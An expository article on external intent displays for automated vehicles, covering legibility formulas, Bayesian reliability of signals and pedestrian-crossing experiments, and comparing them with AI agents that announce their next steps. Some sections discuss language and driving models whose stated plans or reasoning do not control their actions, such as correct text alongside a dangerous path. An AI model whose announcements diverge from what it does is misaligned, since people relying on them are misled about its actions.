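# Displays of an AI agent's intended actions: whether they help people predict it, and when they mislead

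## What an intent display is and why vehicles were given one

An intent display is any signal that shows what a vehicle, robot or software agent will do next. The turn indicator on an ordinary car is one example, but the driver has to operate it. Engineers have since built displays that the machine operates itself, mostly for automated vehicles and usually aimed at people crossing the road in front of them.

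One such design is a bar of light at the top of a driverless car's windscreen. The bar is short as the car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, then starts to widen towards both edges of the glass to signal that the car is about to yield. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* and tried it out at a zebra crossing and in a parking lot.

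People who work alongside AI agents in office software now face a similar situation. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. An agent working in a shared document might post "next I will merge these files". The person working with it can let the merge go ahead, object to it, or first move their own work out of the way. Like the pedestrian, they have to decide before the machine acts, using only its announcement and its behaviour so far.

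Intent displays have been studied for much longer on vehicles. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) found 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025, most of them from after 2017. Researchers call the device an external human–machine interface, or eHMI. It is an external display: a light, symbol, text or sound on the outside of an automated vehicle that communicates with other road users.

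### Intent, state and instruction

Some external displays are state displays, which show a vehicle's present condition rather than its next action. The middle part of Habibovic and colleagues' light bar is one, because it glows whenever the vehicle is driving itself, whether or not anybody is nearby. The turquoise marker lamps for automated driving, for which Mercedes-Benz has obtained approval, are also state displays. Changes in the light bar's width display intent. The bar widens to signal something that has not happened yet, and it shrinks back to the middle when the car is about to set off again.

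A display can also show an instruction, such as WALK, from which the pedestrian must infer what the car will do. Designers often mix different kinds of message. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, describe a system from the ride-hailing company Lyft that turns the car's windows into screens, with messages including "yielding" and "safe to cross". Unlike "yielding", which is only about the car, "safe to cross" is about the whole road, including any vehicle coming the other way.

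Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020), in *Taming the eHMI jungle*, sorted 70 proposed designs by what they communicate when a car and another road user have to settle who goes first. Thirty-nine conveyed what the vehicle was going to do, 29% gave advice or instructions, and only two reported the vehicle's current action, such as braking. They class "waiting for you" as advice, although grammatically it describes the car, because it makes the car's next move depend on the pedestrian's. They also warn that a pedestrian may take a message that the car is yielding as an invitation to cross.

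State messages carry a similar risk. Some displays report what the vehicle has detected. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a survey of the arguments for and against external vehicle displays, mentions one that answered a pedestrian's hand gesture with "I SEE YOU". A pedestrian could easily take that as a promise to stop, but a car can recognise a road user and still not yield, a case that Dey and colleagues' scheme includes.

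The wording of a display affects whether people read it as an instruction or as a description of the car. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, showed 103 engineering students still images of a car with one of six texts on its bumper and had them answer yes or no to the statement "I can cross". WALK and DON'T WALK are instructions, BRAKING and DRIVING describe the car, and GO and STOP could be either. Most participants answered yes for GO and no for STOP, so they read the ambiguous words as addressed to themselves. In an earlier online study by Fridman and colleagues, however, most people thought they could cross when the car displayed STOP, perhaps because the word was red and they associated it with a brake light.

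Participants in Eisma and colleagues' experiment rated the instructions clearest, at around 9 out of 10, compared with a little over 7 for BRAKING and DRIVING. BRAKING is less clear partly because a car can brake for many reasons other than stopping for the pedestrian. Participants saw only a still image, so they could not check the word against the car's speed, which would probably have helped. Replacing words with lights does not solve the problem. In Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter's *Survey on eHMI concepts* (2019), respondents generally judged text the clearest, and a considerable proportion mistook displays without text for a sensor.

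Most researchers advise against displaying instructions to pedestrians, clear as they are, because the vehicle is in a poor position to give them. Habibovic and colleagues required that their design not urge pedestrians to cross, since other road users might pose a risk that the vehicle has not detected. Rouchitsas and Alm add that several pedestrians may be looking at the same display, and that the right action for one may be wrong for another. De Winter and Dodou are less sure. They point out that traffic lights instruct pedestrians all the time, and that an instruction could be safe if the vehicle can establish that the crossing is clear. That is difficult to establish, though, and a display that announces only the car's own next move does not have to meet this condition.

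### Reading a machine from its movement

People have always been able to judge what a vehicle will do from the way it moves. Speed, distance and braking are implicit cues, meaning that people read them as messages although nobody designed them that way. Pedestrians rely mostly on these cues, so a display is useful only to the extent that it adds to what people can already tell from the movement.

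*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. In the paper's strict sense, a robot's movement is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer the goal from the movement so far. A movement is predictable to the extent that it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

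Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two side-by-side cups. A straight reach is predictable because anyone who knew the target would expect it, but for most of the reach the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out wide, away from the wrong cup, an onlooker can tell early which one it is going for, but someone who already knew will find the detour strange. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and early clarity about the goal can conflict.

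In a broader sense, legibility is how well people can tell what an agent will do next from whatever evidence they have. A light or a line of text can improve legibility in this broader sense without changing how the agent moves, which is a large part of the appeal.

An intent display also gives people something new to trust. Trusting a display means being willing to act on it. Ideally, this trust is calibrated, high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Overreliance is acting on the display without checking it against other available evidence. For example, a pedestrian overrelies on a car's display light if they step out because it has changed, even though the car has not slowed down. Many people did this in a virtual-reality experiment.

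### The absent driver

Drivers and pedestrians now communicate by looking at each other, nodding, and waving each other through. These exchanges disappear with an automated vehicle, where the person in the driver's seat may be reading or there may be no person at all. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, called the result a "social interaction void". Research on intent displays began with the argument that an external display would replace this lost communication.

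Some evidence suggests that eye contact between pedestrians and drivers matters. Habibovic and colleagues cite an observational study in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers, and another in which about 68% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who sought eye contact, compared with about 45% when the pedestrian did not. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers hid the steering wheel of a right-hand-drive car and installed a dummy one for pedestrians to see. Many pedestrians indicated that they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because they would have no confirmation that it had detected them. Most were willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact.

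These findings show that people look for a driver's attention and like to have it, but not that crossing depends on it. De Winter and Dodou list ordinary conditions in which a pedestrian cannot see a driver's eyes, including darkness, sunglasses and glare on the windscreen. People still cross in these conditions. Sceptics conclude that there is no gap for a display to fill, and that a vehicle communicates enough by braking early and clearly.

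An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou also discuss, suggests that eye contact with the driver matters in a fairly narrow range of situations. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt it was safe to cross, while the experimenters varied when the driver made eye contact and when the car yielded. Eye contact had no effect while the car was too far away for participants to see it, and it did not persuade them to cross in front of a car that was driving off. When the car was slowing down or waiting, however, eye contact made them considerably more willing to cross. Pedestrians therefore lose useful information when there is no driver, but mainly at close range and low speed, when they can already see much of what the car is doing. Replacing that information is, on its own, a modest reason for external displays.

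### The plan the vehicle already has

De Winter and Dodou offer a different argument, which does not depend on what drivers do. They describe an automated vehicle as working in a loop. Cameras, radar and other sensors collect data, and software identifies the objects around the vehicle. A planner then computes where the vehicle will go and when it will slow down, and the vehicle carries out that plan. The vehicle therefore contains, at any moment, a description of its next actions, which a display could show to other people.

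Human drivers also have plans, but de Winter and Dodou call drivers' knowledge "fuzzy and private". A driver can signal a turn, but an ordinary car has no control for signalling "I am going to slow down in two seconds" or "I am going to hold this speed", and few drivers could operate one reliably. A brake light comes on only once the driver is braking, and it faces backwards.

A display can show that a car will stop before the car begins to brake. De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which the approaching car began to brake 35 metres from the pedestrian. In one condition the display changed to its yielding message at 50 metres, so for 15 metres it was the only evidence that the car would stop. Eye contact could hardly have provided this evidence, because a driver's eyes are visible only when the car is close. De Winter and Dodou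 say such displays make "superhuman performance" possible, meaning that traffic could run more safely and efficiently than it does with human drivers. They regard the display as an addition to present-day traffic, whereas in the absent-driver argument it replaces the signals a driver would have given.

This seems to be the stronger of the two arguments, because the sceptics' best evidence doesn't weaken it. Even if eye contact hardly matters in traffic, an early announcement of braking would be just as useful. The argument also explains why a display should show the vehicle's intent rather than its current state. Habibovic and colleagues chose to show the vehicle's future state for a similar reason, which was that pedestrians can see the current one for themselves.

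But it depends on the machine having a plan before the movement reveals it, on that plan governing the movement, and on the display taking its message from the plan. In the loop that de Winter and Dodou describe, these conditions are met almost automatically, because the same computed course goes to the brakes and to the light. The two will disagree only if something breaks or the plan changes. Habibovic and colleagues allowed for changes of plan by having the yielding signal cancel if, for instance, the pedestrian turned and walked away. Their experiments could not test the link between plan and light, however, because a human driver was secretly standing in for the automation.

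A display that always matches the vehicle's plan can still mislead. A car may fail to detect a pedestrian at the kerb and light its yielding signal for somebody further down the road. The signal is accurate, but the pedestrian at the kerb is in danger if they think it is meant for them.

Some newer machines do not have this structure. A driving model, as the term is used here, is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both text about what it will do and a path for the vehicle to follow. The text might give a stated manoeuvre, such as slowing for a cyclist, but nothing in that arrangement by itself guarantees that the path will include it. The same difficulty can arise when a software agent posts a declared plan, a list of the steps it is going to take. If an ordinary program then executes the list step by step, the agent resembles the vehicle with a planner.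 More loosely built agents choose each action afresh, and the list is one piece of text among many that the model takes into account, so it may well influence what they do without controlling it.

A pedestrian or a co-author may be unable to tell by looking whether a planner drives a display or a model merely generates it alongside the action. This raises two questions. The first is whether findings about vehicle displays, on whether they help people predict a machine and when people rely on them too much, also apply to AI agents that announce their next steps. The second is what changes when a model writes the announcement and no fixed planner determines both the announcement and the action.

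## What a display can add to a prediction, in theory

How much a display can add to a prediction depends on how much the movement reveals by itself, and how soon. Dragan and colleagues proposed formulas for this in 2013, for robots reaching towards objects, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) developed them further.

### Two formulas for movement

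Both formulas rest on a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The observer expects an efficient robot, so a cheap path is unsurprising and a wasteful one is surprising. For a complete path to a known goal,

predictability = exp(−C)

The exponential function turns the cost into a score between 0 and 1, which falls quickly as the cost rises.

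Legibility runs in the opposite direction, from the movement to the goal. Suppose the robot started at S and has now reached Q. For each possible goal G, the observer can work out how far out of its way the robot has gone if G is where it is heading:

detour(G) = C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. The probability of each goal is then

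P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour(G)) × P(G)

P(G) is the probability the observer gave that goal before the robot moved, and ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities of all the goals must add up to 1. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. A path that reveals its goal only at the end gets a low score, even though every observer eventually identifies the goal.

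Some invented numbers for the reach towards two cups show how one score can rise while the other falls. The cups are ten units ahead of the robot's hand, one three units to the left and the other three units to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup, the observer initially considers both cups equally likely, and detours are measured in extra path length. Halfway along a straight reach, the detour is zero for the right-hand cup and about 1.5 for the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 82%. If the hand instead swings four units to the right by the halfway mark and then turns in, the detours are about 1.1 and 4.6. The probability rises to 97%, because the observer's estimate depends on the difference between the two detours. But the swing also makes the whole path about 1.1 units longer, which cuts the predictability score to roughly a third of its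 value for the straight reach.

Drivers do something similar when they brake harder than necessary or stop well short of a crossing. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) lists this exaggerated braking among the cues that encourage people to cross.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point, and the legibility formula doesn't include that limit. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-goal example, swinging further out always improves the score, so a robot that maximised it would follow an ever stranger path. At some point, real observers would stop comparing goals and suspect a malfunction. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost. In their user studies, reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), exaggeration within the cap made the goal clearer, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

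The cost function is the weakest part of the account, because it has to match what a particular observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people did not consider a straight reach more predictable when the robot was a bulky two-armed machine. When they asked five more people what path they expected from it, each gave a different answer, and one expected it to move one joint at a time. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten legibility scores with people's guesses from partial videos of a robot arm. In the larger of its two tests, the correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size. People's guesses also depended on the viewing angle, which most of the scores leave out. The formulas explain well why clear movement and expected movement can differ, but they only roughly predict what any one person will infer.

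Knowing the goal sooner may not be enough to help people judge when a robot needs correcting, either. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm and corrected its mistakes. Legible movement did not significantly help them judge when a correction was necessary, but each condition had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

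### A display as a second piece of evidence

A display avoids the trade-off between the two scores, because it leaves the path, and so its cost, unchanged. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, combine the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

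P(intent | movement, signal) ∝ P(movement | intent) × P(signal | intent) × P(intent)

Each piece of evidence counts according to how likely it would be under each possible intent. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the intent is fixed.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) describes a University of Leeds simulator study in which people crossed a virtual road in front of automated cars. Some of the cars turned on a band of light when they were yielding. Each block of 12 approaches had the same mix.

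| | Light on | Light off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Car does not yield | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A pedestrian who knew this mix would put the chance of yielding at 8 in 12, or 2/3, before looking at the light. If the light comes on, the chance rises to 1, because every lit car yields. A light that stays off is also informative. It lowers the chance to 1/3, because only two of the six unlit cars yield. A pedestrian guessing from the mix alone would do best to guess "yields" every time, and would be right in 8 of the 12 approaches. Using the light, they would be right in 10.

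An unlit display is more informative when a larger share of yielding cars light up. In Leeds, three quarters of them did. If only one in ten did, as might happen when few cars have displays, seeing an unlit car would lower the estimated chance that it will yield only from 67% to 64%. Similarly, if a software agent posts a plan before every step, a colleague can infer something from a missing post, but not if the agent posts only now and then.

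An estimate of exactly 1 is too confident for real use, because Bayes' rule can never lower it. A pedestrian who held it would have no reason to watch whether the car was braking. A more cautious pedestrian would treat the light's reliability as unknown and learn it from experience. If every level of reliability seems equally likely at the start, and the signal has been true in s of n lit approaches, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next signal is true as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

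By the end of the third block, participants in Leeds had seen 18 true signals, not counting the practice session. The rule then gives a 19/20, or 95%, chance that the next signal will be true. That signal was false. The light came on, but the car kept its speed. The estimate then drops to 19/21, or about 90.5%. The estimated risk of a false signal roughly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%, but the light still looks fairly reliable.

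The stakes matter more than this change in the estimate. At 95%, stepping out because of the light alone is worthwhile only if being hit is less than 19 times as bad as waiting a moment, and it is far worse than that. So even a perfect record of 18 signals would justify only getting ready to cross when the light comes on, then stepping out once the car brakes. But about a third of the participants walked into the road at the first false signal.

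Laplace's rule also assumes that every signal has the same chance of being false. A lamp that breaks may be wrong every time from then on, so someone who suspects such a fault should lose much more confidence after one error than the rule implies.

### Early enough, and still true

The cars in the Leeds study travelled at 48 km/h, or about 13 metres each second, so a signal that comes one second earlier reaches the pedestrian while the car is about 13 metres further away. For one group of participants, the light came on a second before there was any braking to see, and for the other group it came on a second after the car began to brake. If the car began to brake 43 metres away, the light came on at about 56 metres for the first group and 31 metres for the second.

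But an early signal also encourages people to commit early. In the false-signal trials, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away. At constant speed, the car covered that distance in just under three seconds, which is about how long it takes to walk across the lane, a little over four metres wide, at an ordinary pace.

The earlier a signal comes, the more time the machine has to change its plan. Che and colleagues' robot planned three seconds ahead in half-second steps, carried out only the first step, and then planned again. Their model of the human observer accordingly lets the influence of a signal fade. With two possible intents, the probability that the signal still describes the robot's intent is

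(A e^(−t/M) + 1) ÷ (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

where t is the time since the signal, A sets its initial strength and M sets how slowly it fades. If A is 18, the estimate starts at 95%. It drops to 88% when t equals M and to 65% when t is three times M, and eventually approaches 50%, at which point the signal is worthless.

For a display to improve somebody's prediction, then, several things have to go right:

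- The person has to notice it. In pilot tests at Leeds, some participants missed the original light band, and the researchers made it brighter.
- They have to understand it. The Leeds participants read an explanation of the light beforehand, which a passer-by would not get.
- It has to be addressed to them, and not to somebody further down the road.
- It has to come early enough to affect what they do. An agent that posts "merging files" as the merge starts leaves nobody time to object.
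- It has to be still true when the action comes.
- They need to be able to check it against the machine's behaviour before they commit themselves. A pedestrian can wait for the car to slow down, but a file merge may show nothing until it is over.

Some failures of these conditions are more dangerous than others. A pedestrian who misses a yielding signal or sees it late usually just waits longer, but one who acts on a signal that is out of date or meant for somebody else may be hit. Pedestrians are protected in that case by being able to check the signal against the vehicle's movement, which requires movement they can read. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that people should be able to understand a robot mainly from its movement, with other cues clearing up whatever remains ambiguous.

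### One plan, or two outputs

A pedestrian can learn from a display's record how reliable it has been, but whether it stays reliable depends on what causes the signal. In a vehicle with a fixed planner, the same plan controls both the brakes and the signal lamp. The lamp does not affect the brakes, so the car would still slow down if the lamp's wire were cut.

When a model writes its own announcement, it may produce the text from its input and the text may then determine its action, as a plan would. Or it may produce both the text and the action from the same input, with only a weak link between them. The announcement may then be a reasonable description of what a machine would do in that situation without controlling what this machine does.

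Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, draw this distinction for language models that answer questions. In a causal chain, the question determines the written reasoning, and the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the question determines the answer directly, and the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer already determined. To test which structure applied, they replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether the answers got worse. With GPT-4, now an old model, this cut accuracy on multiplication from 82% to 4% but barely affected addition. The same model can evidently rely on its written reasoning in one task and not in another. Fu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brought models closer to the causal chain, so a weak link between reasoning and answer is not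 a fixed property of language models.

The same kind of test works on driving models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) changes the meaning of a model's text to see whether the path changes with it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes that current models generate the text and the path in parallel. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives examples of correct text accompanied by a dangerous path.

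Suppose that in an ambiguous scene a model writes "yielding" 70% of the time and chooses a yielding path 70% of the time, and that the two choices are independent. They will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In an easy scene, where both figures are 99%, they will agree 98% of the time. Real models probably fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Such a model could still earn people's trust with a long record of accurate announcements in easy scenes, then announce the wrong action in ambiguous ones, where people most need to know what it will do. A fixed planner can also choose badly in an ambiguous scene, but its lamp and its brakes will still follow the same choice.

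A display can still be unsafe when the planner is fixed. The car may light its yielding signal and then replan after the pedestrian has stepped out. It may be stopping for somebody else, which is the real-world case Kaleefathullah and colleagues had in mind when they designed their false signals. The lamp may also be faulty. A dead lamp mostly delays people, but one that is stuck on can lead them to step into the road. Engineers at least know where to look for these problems, and they can test the lamp or cancel the signal when the plan changes. With a weakly linked model, the announcement and the action can disagree even when every component is working as designed.

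### Signals that cost nothing

How much a display can add to a prediction also depends on whether anyone gains from a misleading signal. Lighting a lamp or generating a sentence takes almost no effort, so the signal's existence is no evidence that it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who has private information and a receiver who must act on a message that takes the sender no effort to send. The further apart their interests are, the less the message can convey, and if they are far enough apart, the receiver should ignore it.

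The company that decides when a car's display lights up wants to avoid a collision as much as the pedestrian does, so the pedestrian has good reason to believe a signal that the car is yielding. But each would rather the other waited. A company might save time by having its cars display "not yielding" at every crossing, even when they would stop, until pedestrians learned to ignore the message. Braking is more convincing than a display because a car that slows down has already lost some time. Where interests conflict, penalties for false signals can restore trust in a message that takes no effort to send, but only if someone can compare what the display showed with what the machine did.

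## Experiments in which the vehicle's display is truthful

In most experiments on external displays, the display is always right. If it signals that the car will yield, the car yields. Such experiments show how much a display can help at its best.

### How the experiments work

Many researchers use virtual reality. The participant wears a headset, stands at a virtual kerb and watches cars approach, some with a display and some without. Often the participant presses a button instead of walking. De Winter and Dodou use an early experiment of this kind to illustrate how a display can announce a stop before the car brakes. Its 28 participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Each saw about 340 cars in half an hour, including 45 that yielded. The cars had either no display or one of four: front brake lights, a sweeping bar of light, a smiley or the word WALK. Yielding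 cars always began to brake 35 metres away, but their displays changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres.

Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) used a simpler method, video, in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*. They filmed a real car coming to a stop and showed the videos to 23 people, who swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross rose or fell.

In *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report an experiment at the German Aerospace Center in which 43 people crossed in front of a real van on a test track. Dark film on the windows hid the driver, and all but one participant believed that the van was driving itself. Participants wore ear muffs so that they could not hear the electric motor slowing down, and a laser scanner recorded when they started to cross.

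Experiments usually measure when people start to cross, how safe they say they feel and how much they trust the vehicle. Crossing times from different experiments are not comparable, because researchers measure them from different moments. Lau and colleagues measured from when the van began to brake, while others measure from when the previous car has passed.

Experimenters rarely ask people directly what the car will do next. Lau and colleagues told participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van intended to yield, so when a person started crossing depended partly on their prediction and partly on how cautious they were. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a questionnaire that includes the statement "It's difficult to identify what the system will do next." Responses to this statement measure whether people feel able to predict the vehicle,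 but their predictions could still be wrong.

A display might lead people to cross the road sooner, help them tell yielding cars from non-yielding ones, or raise their trust. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, people may cross sooner only because they have become less careful, or trust a vehicle more without predicting it any better.

### Crossing sooner

The evidence for earlier crossing is fairly good. In the experiment with four displays, participants felt safe for 65% of the 8.4 seconds in which a yielding car without a display approached and stood still. With a display, they felt safe for 74% to 76% of that time, depending on the design, or about 0.8 seconds longer on average. The difference was much larger at some moments. When the car was 20 metres away, at most 5 of the 28 participants felt safe if it had no display or one that had not yet changed, compared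 with 11 to 20 if the display had changed at 50 or 35 metres.

Lau and colleagues compared a van with no display, one with a constant cyan light that meant "automated mode on" (a state display), and one whose light began to pulse 27.5 metres away to signal that it would yield. With the pulsing light, people set off 1.52 seconds after the van began braking, compared with 2.50 seconds with no display and 2.66 seconds with the constant light.

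The van began to brake at either 27.5 or 20 metres. People appeared to set off sooner when it braked late, which surprised the researchers, but this is largely a result of when the clock started. At 30 km/h, the van took 0.9 seconds to cover the extra 7.5 metres. Adding that time puts all the figures on the same clock:

| | Early braking | Late braking, timed from the start of braking | Late braking, timed from the 27.5-metre point |
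|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 3.06 s | 1.94 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing light | 1.96 s | 1.08 s | 1.98 s |

People set off about two seconds after the light began pulsing, whether the van braked at once or 0.9 seconds later. This suggests that many of them were responding mainly to the light. When the van braked late, seven people set off before it had started to slow down.

Training can greatly increase the time saved. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) tested a strip of light at the bottom of a virtual car's windscreen. When the car yielded, part of the strip brightened and moved towards the pedestrian's side. Half of the 30 participants first watched a three-minute video explaining the light. They pressed the button 1.35 seconds earlier with the display than without it, compared with 0.48 seconds for the other half. The video made no significant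 difference when the car had no display, so it seems to have helped people read the light rather than made them bolder in general.

Other results are less favourable. Colley and colleagues put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and gave the automated cars a blinking band of light on all four sides. The band had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road. Drivers entered a junction 1.3 seconds sooner with it, but cyclists entered theirs 1.4 seconds later. In some scenarios, the cyclists also looked at the automated cars more when the band was present, so watching it may have slowed them down. Lau and colleagues mention two earlier experiments, one with a real vehicle and one in a simulator, in which displays had no significant effect on when people began to cross.

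### Telling yielding cars from non-yielding ones

An experiment can show whether a display helps people tell cars that yield from cars that don't only if it includes both kinds and participants are free to misjudge them. Several of these experiments don't meet those conditions. Every car in Tian and colleagues' videos stopped, and so did the car that mattered in each of Colley and colleagues' scenarios. Lau and colleagues' van drove past in two of its eight approaches, but participants knew that this would happen, the light was always off, and nobody tried to cross. Half of the cars in the directional-light experiment did not yield, but the paper reports how early people pressed the button, not how often they pressed it for a car that drove on.

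In the experiment with four displays, participants felt safe for 19% of the approach when a non-yielding car had no display and for 17% to 20% when it had one, a difference that was not significant. The displays therefore made people more willing to cross in front of cars that would stop, but not in front of cars that wouldn't, which is some evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. This was easy to do, however, because the display never changed on a non-yielding car, so participants could do well by treating any change as a sign that the car would stop.

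The clearest test is in *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (Almeida, Pereira and colleagues, 2026). In virtual reality, 41 people decided whether to cross between an ordinary car and an automated car following it. In half the trials, the automated car lit a band when it was 35 metres away. The band was steady if the car was yielding and flashing if it was not. When a non-yielding car followed three seconds behind at 35 km/h, participants crossed in 37% of trials without the signal and 23% with it.

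At 45 km/h, the automated car was more than 35 metres away when the same three-second gap opened, so its band was not yet lit. Participants then crossed in about 37% of trials, whether or not the band was going to flash. This is good evidence that, at the lower speed, the signal made participants less likely to cross in front of a non-yielding car. When the car did yield, the steady band led participants to cross about half a second earlier.

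However, collisions were very rare in the three-second gaps, so many of the crossings in front of non-yielding cars that the flashing band prevented would have been safe. In an earlier simulator experiment by the same group, people instead crossed more often when the display signalled that the car would not stop. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the newer simulation was more realistic and made people more careful. The conflicting results are a good reason to repeat the newer experiment before relying on it.

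### Trusting the vehicle more

People usually report more trust in a vehicle when it has an intent display. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with the blinking band and 2.97 without it. With the band, participants also rated the vehicle as easier to understand (3.93 versus 3.11), felt safer and found the task less mentally demanding. But before each trial without the band, they read that the automated vehicles would not communicate with them through a display. This may have lowered their ratings in those trials by drawing attention to the missing display.

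Lau and colleagues found a smaller effect than they suggest in their abstract. Participants rated their trust significantly higher with the pulsing light (5.53 out of 7) than with the constant light (4.74), but trust did not differ significantly between the pulsing light and no display. Participants did feel safer crossing with the pulsing light (6.01 out of 7) than with no display (5.21).

The constant light may have scored low because of the training. Participants had learned that the light would pulse if the van was going to yield, so when it stayed constant, they may have been waiting for a pulse even though the van was slowing down. A state display may therefore be worse than no display for people who have learned to expect an announcement.

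Trust and behaviour do not always change together. Almeida and colleagues found that their display affected when people crossed, but they report no increase in perceived safety. Colley and colleagues found that pedestrians trusted the cars more but did not set off any sooner. These experiments also do not show that the trust is calibrated. Testing that requires failure trials, in which the display indicates an action that the vehicle does not take.

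### When a display helps most

A display adds more when the vehicle's movement is hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues tested gentle braking, hard braking and an ambiguous pattern in which the car slowed early but then kept up a fairly high speed. Participants said this last car seemed at first to be yielding and then no longer did. A text display asking them to cross made them more willing to do so in all three cases, but its effect was stronger with ambiguous or hard braking than with gentle braking. Similarly, Almeida and colleagues' display had its largest effect on crossings in front of yielding cars when the car was between 25 and 15 metres away. The car began braking at 25 metres, so its braking was only starting to become visible at that stage.

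An early signal also helps more than a late one. In the experiment with four displays, a signal at 50 metres, before any braking, added about 1.2 seconds to the time people felt safe. A signal at 20 metres, well after braking had begun, added only about a third of a second. Timing may also explain why Colley and colleagues' pedestrians set off no sooner. The band began to blink only once the car had stopped, and some participants complained that this was too late. Colley and colleagues recommend signalling while the car is three to five seconds away, although people can't check a signal against the braking until the car starts to slow.

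Familiarity with a display matters most in the first few encounters. In *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding*, people who had watched the video explaining the light felt safer and trusted the car more from their first encounter with it. The others showed no significant increase in either rating until the third encounter, but they had caught up by the eighth. Seeing a few truthful examples therefore had much the same effect on these ratings as an explanation. Each group had only 15 people, so the exact size of the training effect is uncertain.

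Colley and colleagues told participants in written instructions that the light strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a passer-by would understand the light on first seeing it. The paper nevertheless describes the light as unexplained, because the researchers wanted to test whether people would understand it intuitively.

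### Why words need less learning than lights

In the experiment with four displays, each participant saw nine yielding cars in a row with the same kind of display. WALK worked almost as well on the first car as on the last. The brake lights, the sweeping bar and the smiley all worked less well at first and improved significantly with practice. Averaged over all nine cars, the four displays did not differ significantly.

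All four displays changed at the same moments, so they gave the same information about the car. They differed in whether participants already knew what they meant. Anyone who can read English knows what WALK means, but people have to learn what a sweeping cyan bar means by seeing what the car does afterwards. Even the smiley is ambiguous, because a sad face could refer to the car or to the pedestrian. When participants later saw still images of the displays in their yielding state, 27 of the 28 said they would feel safe to cross with WALK, compared with 22 for the smiley, 18 for the brake lights and 17 for the bar.

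This advantage may come partly from WALK being an instruction. The experiment did not include a description such as BRAKING, which Eisma and colleagues' participants found less clear. Three participants in the experiment with four displays also said that the words were hard to read at a distance, and Tian and colleagues' participants had trouble reading text while the car was moving. A software agent that announces its next step in words on a colleague's screen avoids most of these problems, so its announcements should need little learning if the colleague knows what the named action involves.

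### What the designs leave out

Most of these experiments involve one pedestrian and one car whose behaviour matters, with little else to attend to. The directional light was designed to show which pedestrian a car was yielding to, but its experiment had only one pedestrian at a time, so it could not test this. The yielding cars also braked the same way every time, and participants responded faster over repeated trials. Some of that improvement may have come from learning the car's movements rather than the light.

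Colley and colleagues did include distractions, such as bystanders at the kerb and a cyclist crossing the participant's path. They found no sign that these changed the display's effect on trust or understandability. But their participants were all aged 21 to 30, and each scenario lasted less than half a minute. The effects observed on real roads have been weaker.

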